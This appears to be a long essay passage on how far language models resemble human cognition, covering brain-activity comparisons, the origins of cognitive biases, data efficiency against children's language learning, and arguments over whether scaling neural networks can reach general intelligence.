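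Other evidence suggests that brain-like representations help models handle language. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. These models did worse on a large set of language tests than similar models that still matched brain activity. The two results are compatible because a model may need much of the information it shares with the brain to handle language, even if the individual heads that best match an EEG signal do little to solve a puzzle.

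### A global workspace in Claude

Another approach compares models with the brain as global workspace theory describes it. In this theory, many specialised processes run at once, mostly outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. People can then report the information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

Researchers at Anthropic looked for something similar in the company's Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens, which identifies words that a model is ready to say even if it never says them. The method asks how a small change to a vector partway through the network would affect the final vectors, from which the model chooses its words:

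J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

where h(ℓ, t) is the vector for token t at layer ℓ, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand varied prompts, so that it captures what a vector generally disposes the model to say and not its effect in one particular text.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five, but the lens picked up words such as "halfway", "thoughts" and "consciousness" in the middle layers. The researchers found that representations of this kind have five properties associated with conscious access in people. The model can report them, bring them to mind on instruction, reason with them and use them flexibly in different tasks, and they make up only a small part of its internal activity. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently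 but struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues claim that these representations play a similar role to the brain's workspace, but not that Claude has the same architecture. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back and on sharp competition between processes, whereas a transformer passes information forward through its layers for each token. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences.

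The ability to report is the weakest evidence of the five properties, because the lens was designed to find representations the model can put into words, while the other four properties did not follow from the method. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a less obvious prediction. If a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to report its thoughts, training it to say different things about a situation should change how it acts there. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement.

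### What internal evidence adds to behavioural evidence

Brain scores are more like behavioural evidence than they may seem. Both compare how two systems respond to the same material, so neither can establish that the systems share a procedure at Marr's algorithmic level.

Researchers can learn more by changing a model's internal activity than by only observing it. The novelty heads attend to the symbol that is often the answer, so someone who only observed them might conclude that the model relies on them to find the answer. But when researchers switched them off, the model could mostly manage without them. Comparing the model's answers with people's could not have ruled out that conclusion.

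Researchers can rarely run the same experiment on people. They can switch off any attention head in a model, but for the human brain they mostly have recordings that average over many cells and evidence from injuries. So they can often learn which representations a model needs without knowing whether people need the same ones. Even when both need a representation, the model may have learned it from human text or developed it because the task requires it.

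## Do models resemble people because they copy human text or because they compute alike?

Both explanations are probably right, in proportions that vary from one pattern to another. Small networks never trained on sentences reproduce some human patterns of choice and recall, so copying human writing can't be the whole explanation. But pretraining, which uses mostly human text, seems to shape models' biases more than later training does. Some resemblances may also be limited to the answers, because a system can predict what people write without thinking as they do.

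### Three explanations and what each predicts

Supporters of the distillation explanation argue that pretraining a language model on human text resembles training one network to copy another. People's thinking shapes what they write, so a network that learns to predict the text partly learns to emulate the minds that wrote it. Text records that thinking incompletely, but a network trained on enough of it can fill in the gaps, much as software can reconstruct a picture from a small share of its pixels. If this explanation is right, human quirks and biases in a language model are unsurprising.

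Critics reply that a predictor need not resemble what it predicts. A programmer can work out what a Python program will print without executing machine code in her head. Predicting text can also be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. Its writer only had to multiply the primes, but a perfect predictor would have to factor the product. Pretraining also rewards a model for predicting when a writer will make mistakes, but the model need not be prone to those mistakes itself, just as an actress can play a careless character without being careless.

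This argument is most convincing for a perfect predictor, but real models are far from perfect and have limited computation. For them, the way to predict a systematic human mistake with the least computation may be to run the same faulty procedure. They may also copy the steps that people write down, because those steps lead to right answers. Human brains, like these models, constantly make predictions, in their case about what the senses will detect next.

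The convergence explanation is that similar problems and limits push different learners towards similar solutions. Sharks and dolphins, for example, have similar shapes because both must move quickly through water. Psychologists explain some human biases this way. People remember recent events best, and recent events are also the most likely to matter again. People also forget at a rate that matches how quickly topics drop out of news articles and emails. A network trained on data with the same statistics might develop the same bias, even if people wrote none of that data.

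A thought experiment separates the three. Suppose that aliens trained a language model on their own internet.

| Explanation | The model trained on alien text | A model trained on human text, given unfamiliar material |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Thinks like the aliens | Carries human habits over to the new material |
| Prediction without likeness | Works much like our language models, and like neither species | Makes errors that reflect its design and training statistics |
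| Convergence | Resembles people wherever the aliens' problems and limits match ours | Has trouble where any learner with similar limits would |

There is no alien text to try this on, but the output of computer programs is a partial substitute. In one informal test, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 continued a Python session in which *a* was 3 and *b* was 5 until a command swapped them. It then gave *a* divided by *b* as 1.0, although the answer is 5/3. The person who ran the test thought this looked like a slip by someone not paying attention, which a real Python interpreter would never make. Others objected that an inattentive person would more likely forget the swap and answer 0.6. The model also repeated the error, but a good predictor should assign a higher probability to errors once a transcript contains one. This one mistake is compatible with all three explanations, so researchers need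 to control what a network learns from to tell them apart.

### When do models acquire their biases?

A model could pick up human biases from the text it reads in pretraining or from the example answers it sees in post-training. To separate these two sources, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of example answers and on the other's. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which gave twelve models.

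Each model then received a score between −1 and 1 on each of 32 biases. For anchoring, the model had to choose an allocation level under two prompts, one of which began with a question about whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. A positive score means the extra question moved the answer in the direction expected of people, and a negative score means it moved the answer the other way.

Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. Models with the same pretrained base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. Sharing a set of example answers made less difference (1.24 against 1.28). The groups overlapped a good deal either way. On the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 for overlapping ones, grouping by base scored 0.10 and grouping by example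 answers scored 0.03. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

This result suggests when models acquire their biases, but not why. OLMo and T5 differ in both design and pretraining text, so either could explain the effect of the base model. Llama 2 and Mistral are much closer in design, which makes the text a more likely cause.

Simple copying also fails to explain why some biases run in opposite directions in different models. Two models that had only absorbed the habits of the people who wrote their training text should at least lean the same way. With their usual post-training, T5 showed the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure gain (0.17), while OLMo leaned the opposite way (−0.13). On one measure of belief bias, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32.

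Before post-training, both models scored close to zero on these measures. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves hidden tendencies that later training brings out. The pretrained models may instead have followed the questions too poorly to show any bias, like the smallest models tested on Hagendorff and colleagues' trick questions.

Later training can change a model's biases as well as reveal existing ones. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 through its post-training. The total share of bias it measured rose from 35.8% after training on example answers to 46.2% after training on preferences and 51.5% after training on checkable tasks. One component, which the study calls deep bias, stayed near its pretrained level, while the rest kept growing. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that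 reward models, which score answers during post-training, inherit leanings from their pretrained base, but that these shrink with more data on people's preferences.

According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), a transformer with random weights already favours some tokens over others, and traces of these preferences persist after training. The preferences come from the architecture and the random starting weights, not from human writing, but there is no sign that people share them.

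### Does writing pass on a way of thinking?

If text carries the thinking behind it, a model that reads a person's work should be able to approach a new problem as that person would. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 3,422 papers by 217 AI researchers. A model read a researcher's earlier papers, then had to produce the reasoning for a paper on a topic the researcher took up later. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano rated that reasoning from 1 to 5 on several aspects of consistency with the researcher's thinking, such as whether it started from the same kind of premise.

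On that aspect, Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 with no papers and 3.02 with the researcher's papers on other topics. Another researcher's papers lowered the score to 2.74, and the researcher's own papers on the same topic raised it to 3.55. The model apparently gained from papers on the topic, but hardly at all from examples of the researcher's thinking on other topics.

This is only weak evidence against distillation, because the models read the papers in a prompt rather than training on them, and a small language model did the rating. A model could also absorb habits that most people share without being able to imitate any one person.

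### Human-like patterns without human language

In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a very small transformer, with about 10 million weights, on nothing but a million sums. To compare two gambles rationally, a person has to work out the expected value of each,

EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ,

where each payoff xᵢ counts in proportion to its probability pᵢ. A 50% chance of $100 is worth 0.5 × 100 = $50. The sums gave the network practice in this arithmetic, but contained no words, no choices and no human answers.

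Zhu and colleagues then wrote gambles as sums, saved the vectors the network produced for them, and measured how much of the variation in people's choices those vectors could account for. They did the same for choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The table gives the results for the largest dataset of each kind.

| What the network learned from | Risky choices | Sooner or later rewards |
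|---|---|---|
| Sums with realistic numbers | 70.8% | 95.5% |
| Sums with evenly spread numbers | 69.3% | 96.1% |
| Realistic numbers, but half the answers with the wrong sign | 61.4% | 80.1% |
| Nothing (untrained) | 21.0% | 21.1% |

Zhu and colleagues matched the realistic numbers to human data, namely English phrases for probability and payments from British bank accounts. But the evenly spread numbers did about as well on these two datasets, so hidden traces of human behaviour can't explain the result.

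The match is less impressive than it looks, however. As with brain scores, a statistical model turned the network's vectors into predictions of what people chose; the network did not choose between gambles itself. People also often prefer the gamble with the higher expected value, so any network that represents expected values well will predict many of their choices. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people's departures from rational choice may come largely from errors in calculating expected values. A test of that idea would need to check whether the network reproduces those departures, not just the overall pattern of choices.

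A memory experiment separates the two explanations more cleanly. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (*Lost in the Middle*, 2025) trained small GPT-2 and Llama networks from scratch on lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns. The order was random, so the networks had no sentences to learn from. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and another was to recall only the last few words, up to seven.

Networks that learned to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, as people do, while those that learned to recall the last few words were best at the latest ones. The GPT-2 networks that learned both tasks at once remembered the two ends of a list better than the middle, the classic human pattern. Llama made almost no errors but began its recall from either end. Salvatore and colleagues got similar results when networks had to fill in missing parts of random strings of symbols.

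The advantage for recent words is unsurprising, since the second task tested them more often. The preference for the beginning is more interesting, because the first task tested every position equally. This preference also appeared in a recurrent network, which reads from left to right, but not in T5, which can attend to the whole list in both directions. So the task produced the human pattern only in networks that, like people, read the list in order, as the convergence explanation predicts.

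Even so, the mechanism may differ from the human one. In transformers, some attention heads give most of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted this, the models no longer favoured the beginning of the list and became worse at recalling the whole list, but not at recalling the last few words. The experiment gives no evidence that people have an equivalent. *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026) also warns that, in language simulations, networks sometimes reproduce the patterns of human learners through quite different mechanisms.

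Some cognitive scientists see convergence in full-sized language models too. In Sutton's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, Richard Lewis of the University of Michigan reports that a transformer's pattern of attention to earlier words predicts how long readers look at a word. His colleague Chandra Sripada sees a split in language models between automatic processing and slower processing that draws on the context, similar to the fast and slow thinking psychologists describe in people. He had assumed that evolution hard-wired this split. Because these models learned from human text, their similarities to people are weaker evidence of convergence than those of networks trained on sums or random lists. But ordinary text doesn't record how long readers look at each word, so a model could hardly have copied that reading pattern directly.

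### Lappin's case that models handle language differently

The computational linguist Shalom Lappin argues that models often match or beat people at language while processing it differently. His review, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), gives the example of experiments in which people and models rate how natural a sentence sounds. When people first read a passage of text, their ratings move towards the middle of the scale, so bad sentences seem better and good ones worse. Seeing a picture first has almost no such effect on people, but it does move models' ratings towards the middle.

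The same models predicted people's ratings well, with a correlation of up to 0.89. They probably differ from people here because people seem able to ignore the picture, while a transformer keeps it in its input along with everything else. If the models had copied human judgement, they would not show a human effect in the one setting where people lack it.

Models also have less trouble than people with long, nested sentences. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", a reader has to connect "holds" to "the man", which people find harder the more words come between them. GPT-2 did worse than chance on such sentences, but it was given no instructions or examples. When Andrew Lampinen gave two versions of the model Chinchilla two worked examples, the smaller did at least as well as people and the larger beat them on almost every type of sentence. This supports Oh and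 Linzen's view that models lack the memory limits that shape human reading. If models and people face different limits, the convergence explanation itself predicts different behaviour.

The review also compares stories that people and five models wrote for a series of film images. People's stories scored 0.50 for coherence, and the best model's scored 0.45. The human stories were also much harder for language models to predict. For Qwen3-VL, predicting the next token was on average like choosing among about 14 equally likely options in the human stories, compared with three or four in stories by other models. Lappin suggests that this may reflect greater human originality. But models may predict one another's stories more easily simply because their styles are similar.

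Lappin's conclusions about reasoning are less secure. He argues that models rely on recognising patterns and generalise poorly to new kinds of problem, but much of the evidence comes from BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o, none of which is a reasoning model. The study of planning problems that he cites did not test people on them. One of the newer models in the review, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, beat four human experts at diagnosing medical images, although the test questions may have been in its training data.

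### Models trained on a child's amount of text

Lappin also concludes that models learn less efficiently than people. The BabyLM Challenge, which limits how much text a model may train on, allows a fairly direct comparison for grammar. This comparison bears on Noam Chomsky's 1965 argument that children must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider, because what they hear is compatible with endlessly many grammars, yet they reliably arrive at the right one. Language models have no such built-in constraints. If they could learn grammar from as little language as a child hears, Chomsky's argument would be much weaker and the convergence explanation would be stronger.

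So far, models trained on about as many words as a child hears have not matched people on tests of grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best models from the challenge and related work. The main test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 50% and individual people score about 90%. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, when they have heard roughly 50 million words.

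The models do worse on the constructions at the centre of Chomsky's argument. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", the verb of the main clause, rather than "is", the first verb. Small models tend to follow word order instead of sentence structure, and score barely above chance on questions like this. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of such constructions. *CxMP* (2026) tested models trained on child-sized amounts of data with questions such as who provided the receipt in "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", and also found them near chance on many constructions.

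GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn differently, since a model that learned like a child should learn better from speech to children. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much such speech matters. The comparison also favours the models in one respect, because many of them were trained on the same text up to ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

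Bazin and colleagues claim only that these models haven't proved Chomsky wrong, not that he was right. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) goes further and argues that language models fail to distinguish possible human languages from impossible ones. One would expect this of a general-purpose predictor that learns any regular pattern, whether or not a human community could use it.

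These results count against the idea that networks and children learn in the same way, but a large model could still come to behave like people in another way. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) treats language models' need for so much data as evidence that they lack human-like inductive biases, which are a learner's preferences for some solutions over others. It adds that pretraining can give a network quite different preferences from those it started with. If a model acquires human-like preferences this way, they come from human text, as the distillation explanation holds.

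### How large is the data gap?

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a person's training data. One estimate starts from the speed of neurons, which might allow a person to think at about ten tokens a second. Over thirty years, day and night, that makes

10 tokens × 31.5 million seconds a year × 30 years ≈ 9.5 billion tokens.

Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 620 times as many.

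The gap is far wider if we count only language. If a token averages three quarters of a word, Olmo 3 was trained on about 4.4 trillion words, or 44,000 times the 100 million that a child may encounter by age 12. This ratio is the better comparison for learning grammar. The smaller ratio suits claims about experience in general, but it depends on a guess about the speed of thought and treats a moment of experience as equal to a token.

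Part of the gap may come from how developers use their compute. With roughly the same amount, they could train a network the size of a brain on one lifetime of data or a network a hundred times smaller on far more data. They have chosen the smaller networks, so neural networks may need less data than developers currently use.

A common reply to the charge of inefficiency is that the count leaves out most of what people learn from. Children see and touch the things that adults talk about, and adults help them by gesturing and looking at the same objects. Evolution has also tuned the human brain over millions of generations, while a language model starts from random weights.

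The senses supply a great deal of data, whereas evolution shapes how the brain develops and what it learns easily. A human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. That is enough to specify these traits but far too little to store the experience of earlier generations. The reply makes language models look less wasteful, but it also implies that children start with learning preferences that models lack. If so, models have to get from text some of what children get from their genes and senses, and they are most likely to differ from people where text is a poor substitute.

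## Is the resemblance evidence that neural networks can reach general intelligence?

The resemblance is evidence that neural networks can reach general intelligence, but most of it is weak. A model trained on human text would probably make human-like mistakes whether or not networks of its kind could ever become generally intelligent, so finding those mistakes tells us little about whether they can. A similarity that human text can't explain would be stronger evidence.

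The human brain is a network of neurons, so neural networks can reach general intelligence if the term includes brains. The harder question is whether artificial networks of roughly the present kind could reach it with more computation, data and training. Researchers disagree about this question, and some use the resemblance to answer it.

### The argument step by step

The argument took shape in 2019 and 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-2 and then GPT-3. No single writer set out every step, but put together it runs like this:

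1. The brain is a network of simple units that learns largely by predicting what its senses will detect next.
2. A language model is also a network that learns by predicting.
3. When language models fail, they often fail as people do when they are dreaming, distracted or young.
4. A distracted brain uses the same machinery as an alert one, only less effectively.
5. The gap between a language model and an alert adult may therefore also be a matter of degree, and larger networks with more training could close it.

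### Is the brain a learned predictor?

Predictive coding is a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will detect and adjusts its connections when its predictions are wrong. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander uses the theory to argue against dismissing language models as mere next-token predictors. Predicting what a tiger will do next requires knowing about tigers, so a brain that learns to predict well also learns about the world. The genome is too small to hold all this knowledge, so evolution supplied ways of learning it. AI developers similarly gave networks a learning algorithm instead of writing the knowledge in by hand.

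Alexander separates how a system learned from how it now works. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, but people don't do arithmetic by thinking about reproduction. Likewise, Claude was trained to predict text, but it need not work by looking up which words tend to follow which. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude determines where to break a line of text. They found that it represents numbers, such as the character count, as positions on helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves.

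This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a system trained to predict text can't reason. It doesn't establish that models and brains learn alike, and Alexander himself calls the analogy close but not exact. One difference is that a model can't influence the text it sees in pretraining, whereas a child can drop a spoon to find out what happens.

Researchers also disagree about how much of human intelligence is learned. According to the evolved modularity hypothesis, which Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made influential, the mind is a collection of specialised mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems. If this is right, a general learning algorithm may miss much of what makes people intelligent. According to the universal learning hypothesis, the brain mostly runs one general learning procedure, and the intelligence it reaches depends mainly on how much computation goes into training.

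Supporters of universal learning regard the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. They estimate that its larger size about tripled the computation used to train it, and that a longer childhood about tripled it again. In their view, this roughly tenfold increase was enough for language to appear. If so, no special ingredient separates people from other primates, and AI developers may not need one either.

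The same people count the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as confirmation, because networks with no built-in module for grammar or physics learned a wide range of skills. But this progress is better evidence about what learning can achieve than about how the brain is organised. Cosmides, for example, explained people's success with the drinking-age version of the Wason task by an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats. Language models also do better when the task uses familiar social rules. They have no such evolved mechanism, but they learned from text written by people who may have one.

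### Dreaming, inattention and GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, after training it on about 8 million web pages. In one sample, it continued a sentence about Legolas and Gimli from *The Lord of the Rings* charging at a group of orcs. GPT-2 wrote a battle, brought in other characters from the book and gave them speeches about remembering the day. But characters came and went for no reason, the story jumped to an unrelated scene in Rivendell, and the number of magic Rings changed from one to two.

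In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), Alexander compared the GPT-2 passage to a dream and argued that the likeness was no coincidence. He cited a theory by Hobson, Hong and Friston that the brain predicts its sensations both awake and asleep, but the senses correct those predictions only when it is awake. GPT-2 similarly continued from a prompt with nothing to check its output against.

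Alexander considered two technical explanations for why unchecked prediction would turn strange, though he admitted he didn't fully understand them. He then suggested a simpler one: "maybe this is just what bad prediction machines sound like". A sleeping brain and GPT-2 both predict worse than a waking person. Keeping track of characters and settings may be the hardest part of prediction, and so the first to fail.

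The argument about scale needs this simpler explanation, because that explanation implies that better predictors should write less dreamlike stories. They do, and in Lappin's review the best model's stories were almost as coherent as people's. But almost any theory of language models would predict this improvement, because a system has to connect distant sentences to keep a plot consistent, which is difficult whether or not the system works like a brain.

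Another reader of GPT-2's samples compared them with the work of people who aren't concentrating. When skimmed, the samples looked like real news stories or a mediocre pupil's homework. Careful reading turned up absurdities, such as unicorns that scientists named for their distinctive horn but that had four horns in the next sentence. Some of the reader's acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong even when asked to look. On this account, GPT-2 had matched what people do without concentrating, but not what they do when they think hard.

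But if people can talk fluently with little thought, fluent text from a model is poor evidence that the model can think. The same reader had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, though most could not solve a simple maths problem. Similarly, the economist Robin Hanson noticed from student essays that many students learn which words go together but give the wrong answer when a question depends on the underlying idea. Language models might therefore match people first in the activities that reveal least about general intelligence.

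Overlooking an absurdity while reading is also different from writing one. Readers often miss a repeated "the" because they correct it automatically, and they may do the same with a muddled story. A tired journalist might not notice the extra horns in someone else's article but would be unlikely to add them to her own.

The errors on Hagendorff and colleagues' trick questions resemble inattention more closely. GPT-3 gave the tempting answers that hurried people give, and GPT-4 mostly did not. We would expect this if scale and training could turn a distracted reasoner into a careful one. Yet the later model o1 was less accurate when the correct output was an improbable string of words, an error that a person would avoid by taking more care. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical essay from the time of GPT-3, gives a clearer example of a mistake unlike a human's. When asked how many eyes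 a horse has, GPT-3 answered four.

### The scaling hypothesis

The best-known argument that scale can close the gap is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. The hypothesis is that intelligence results from simple units and simple learning algorithms, given enough computation and varied enough experience. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2 but similar in design. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

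Gwern explains how prediction could force a network to learn general methods. A method of addition takes up as much space in a network as tens of thousands of memorised sums, so memorising is easier early in training. But internet text contains far more sums than that. A memorised list either fails on new ones or becomes too large, and eventually the simplest way to predict the text is to add. Text also contains many slightly different tasks, so a network may do better by learning how to pick up new tasks than by learning each one separately.

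Larger networks also improved in a regular way. Their average prediction error, L, fell as training computation, C, increased:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α,

where C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the results. If α is 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. GPT-3 continued the trend that researchers had measured in smaller models.

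The formula predicts error but not abilities, so Gwern had no way to calculate which abilities would appear as the error fell further. Resemblance to people helps fill this gap, because Gwern also claimed that networks become more human-like with scale, citing the errors of image networks and a 2020 comparison of language models with brain activity.

The evidence that models become more like people as they improve has weakened. When Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the comparison between models and the brain, better prediction was no longer linked to a closer match among models that use context. Larger models behave more like people in CogGym, but not consistently in CogBattery. The evidence that scale makes models more capable is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them more like people.

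### What a model's success implies about human abilities

A different argument does not depend on shared mistakes. Bengio and Conitzer, in *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?* (2024), begin with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at a superhuman level by searching efficiently through possible moves. Its success showed that top-level chess requires nothing more complicated than such a search, even though human players examine far fewer moves and rely more on intuition. By the same reasoning, if language models write fluent and coherent text, then writing such text requires nothing more complicated than the techniques behind these models. The models have billions of weights, but the algorithm that trains them is short enough to learn at university.

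Bengio and Conitzer's argument requires only that language models perform as well as people, which is the weakest kind of similarity. They don't infer that people produce language in the same way. The argument is still useful, because each ability that a simple method reproduces can be ruled out as something AI can't have.

One objection is that Deep Blue worked out its own moves, whereas language models may be repeating what people wrote. Bengio and Conitzer reply that people repeat one another more than they like to admit, and that models write sensibly about subjects they can't have seen before. It is hard to verify that any one subject is new to a model, so they suggest drawing subjects at random from a set much larger than the training data.

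Success on such a test would rule out simple copying, but it would not establish that the same techniques could invent language without human examples to learn from. Children also learn language from other people, so this limitation matters more when comparing a model with the whole history of human thought than when comparing it with an individual.

Bengio and Conitzer wrote before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and they did not claim to know how far the argument extends. Some deliberate or inspired human thought might be beyond such systems, or larger models with richer data might be capable of it too.

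### Marcus's objection: prediction is not understanding

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's view that intelligence comes from experience, with hardly anything built in. GPT-2 had no built-in grammar or concepts of space, time or objects, but it was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Marcus reasoned that if experience were enough, such a system should come to understand what it reads.

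Marcus praised GPT-2's fluency but found that it couldn't follow simple events. When his prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. It completed a prompt about someone who had grown up in Mykonos with the claim that they spoke fluent Creole. Its accuracy on a small benchmark of his own was about 20.6%. He concluded that the experiment with such models had failed so far and that researchers should consider investing in other approaches.

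Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed GPT-2's counting errors to the lack of specific training on numbers. Marcus responded with similar failures about people, animals and places. Later models made these examples obsolete. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for instance, could solve most of the problems in a mathematics competition. GPT-2's mistakes turned out to be much stronger evidence about one network with limited training than about what neural networks can learn.

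If supporters of scaling can blame every failure on too little scale, though, no failure could count against their hypothesis. To make it testable, they have to state in advance how much computation a particular ability will require.

Marcus also had a more general objection, to the claim by OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. He replied that people understand plenty of sentences they didn't predict, such as Shakespeare's comparison of someone to a summer's day. Understanding, he argued, means working out what happened, to whom and why.

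Both men can be right. Understanding may not consist of prediction, but a network may still have to learn to keep track of trophies to predict sentences about them reliably. Gwern makes the same point about addition. We can't tell from prediction scores whether a particular network has learned to keep count or has found a shortcut that works on most sentences, because that depends on its internal process.

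Marcus's test of Locke has another weakness, because a transformer isn't quite a blank slate. In 2001 Marcus had argued that a network needs suitable internal wiring to handle general rules, such as adding "-ed" to any regular verb. Attention gives transformers structure that the networks of the 1990s lacked, so some readers saw GPT-2's good grammar as support for his earlier view. Even if a transformer mastered language completely, that wouldn't settle how children learn it, since they need far fewer words.

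### Can networks go beyond their examples?

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* argues that networks like GPT-3 mainly interpolate, or fill in values between the examples they have seen. A network trained on points from the curve y = x² can fit the curve within the range of those points, but it does not discover the rule and extend the curve beyond them. Science needs rules that extend to new cases, such as Galileo's observation that the time a pendulum takes to swing depends on its length but not its weight. GPT-3 scored only 35% on multiple-choice questions about roughly high-school-level physics concepts, where guessing scores 25%.

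The essay also describes signs that networks learn differently from brains. In a pattern called double descent, a network gets worse at handling new examples as its size or training increases, then improves again. People don't normally get worse at a language when they are given more flashcards.

Some networks do learn exact rules. In what researchers call grokking, small transformers trained on arithmetic have jumped to perfect accuracy after a long period of poor results. According to the essay, this is probably rare. It cites a network trained on over a million examples of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The network did not learn the rules exactly, although its design could represent them. Versions with many more weights than necessary did better, which is some evidence that scaling helps.

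Results from newer models weaken the claim that interpolation is a strict limit. The reasoning models Abe and colleagues tested did far better than people usually do on newly written card problems, although their accuracy still depended on what the rule was about.

### Is learning to behave like a person too hard to compute?

In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a mathematical objection. They imagine an engineer who wants a learning method that can turn a sample of situations, each paired with a human response, into a program that responds as people do. They prove, given standard assumptions in computer science, that this problem is intractable even if the program only has to do somewhat better than chance. The computation required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic machine could do it. They conclude that today's systems are at best decoys, and that people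 who see themselves in these systems get a distorted picture of human thought.

Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how situations and responses are distributed. The pairing of situations with human responses has regularities, and a particular learning method may be well suited to finding them. Many problems are intractable in general but manageable in practice. One example is finding the shortest route through any set of cities, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day.

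Models already predict human answers far better than chance in many experiments, as Centaur and CogGym show. This suggests that much of human behaviour is easier to learn than the worst case, which is compatible with a theorem about the general case. The theorem is also about reproducing human behaviour, and a system could do most intellectual tasks well without behaving like a person.

### Does the present kind of model lack something?

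Some researchers accept that a neural network could be generally intelligent but doubt that a language model will be. According to Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), LeCun thinks the first generally intelligent system may use deep learning but will not be a language model, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

Steven Byrnes starts from the brain and reaches a similar conclusion. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that superintelligence will come from "brain-like AGI", a very different kind of AI from language models. He thinks more than 95% of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree with him. His position shows that someone can accept the first step of the argument, that the brain is a learning network, without accepting the last. If general intelligence depends on how the brain learns, a model could give similar answers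 and still lack that way of learning.

A reader commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that the main gap may instead be language models' lack of any equivalent to the brain regions beneath the cortex. If so, general intelligence might require adding parts to a language model rather than creating a wholly new design. The mistakes that language models share with humans can't settle this dispute, because both sides expect the models to show some human patterns.

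Alexander replies that even a necessary breakthrough might not take long. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the longer something has lasted, the longer it should continue. Applied to the wait for a new breakthrough, it gives

chance of a breakthrough within t years = t / (t₀ + t),

where t₀ is the number of years since the last one. He counts nine years since the transformer, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. This is a rough guess from a single interval, and one more advance of that size might not be enough.

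### How much should a resemblance change a forecast?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let H be the claim that networks of roughly the present kind can reach general intelligence, and let E be a similarity that researchers have found. Then

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The left side is the odds on H after seeing the evidence. The first factor on the right is the odds before seeing it. The second factor, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

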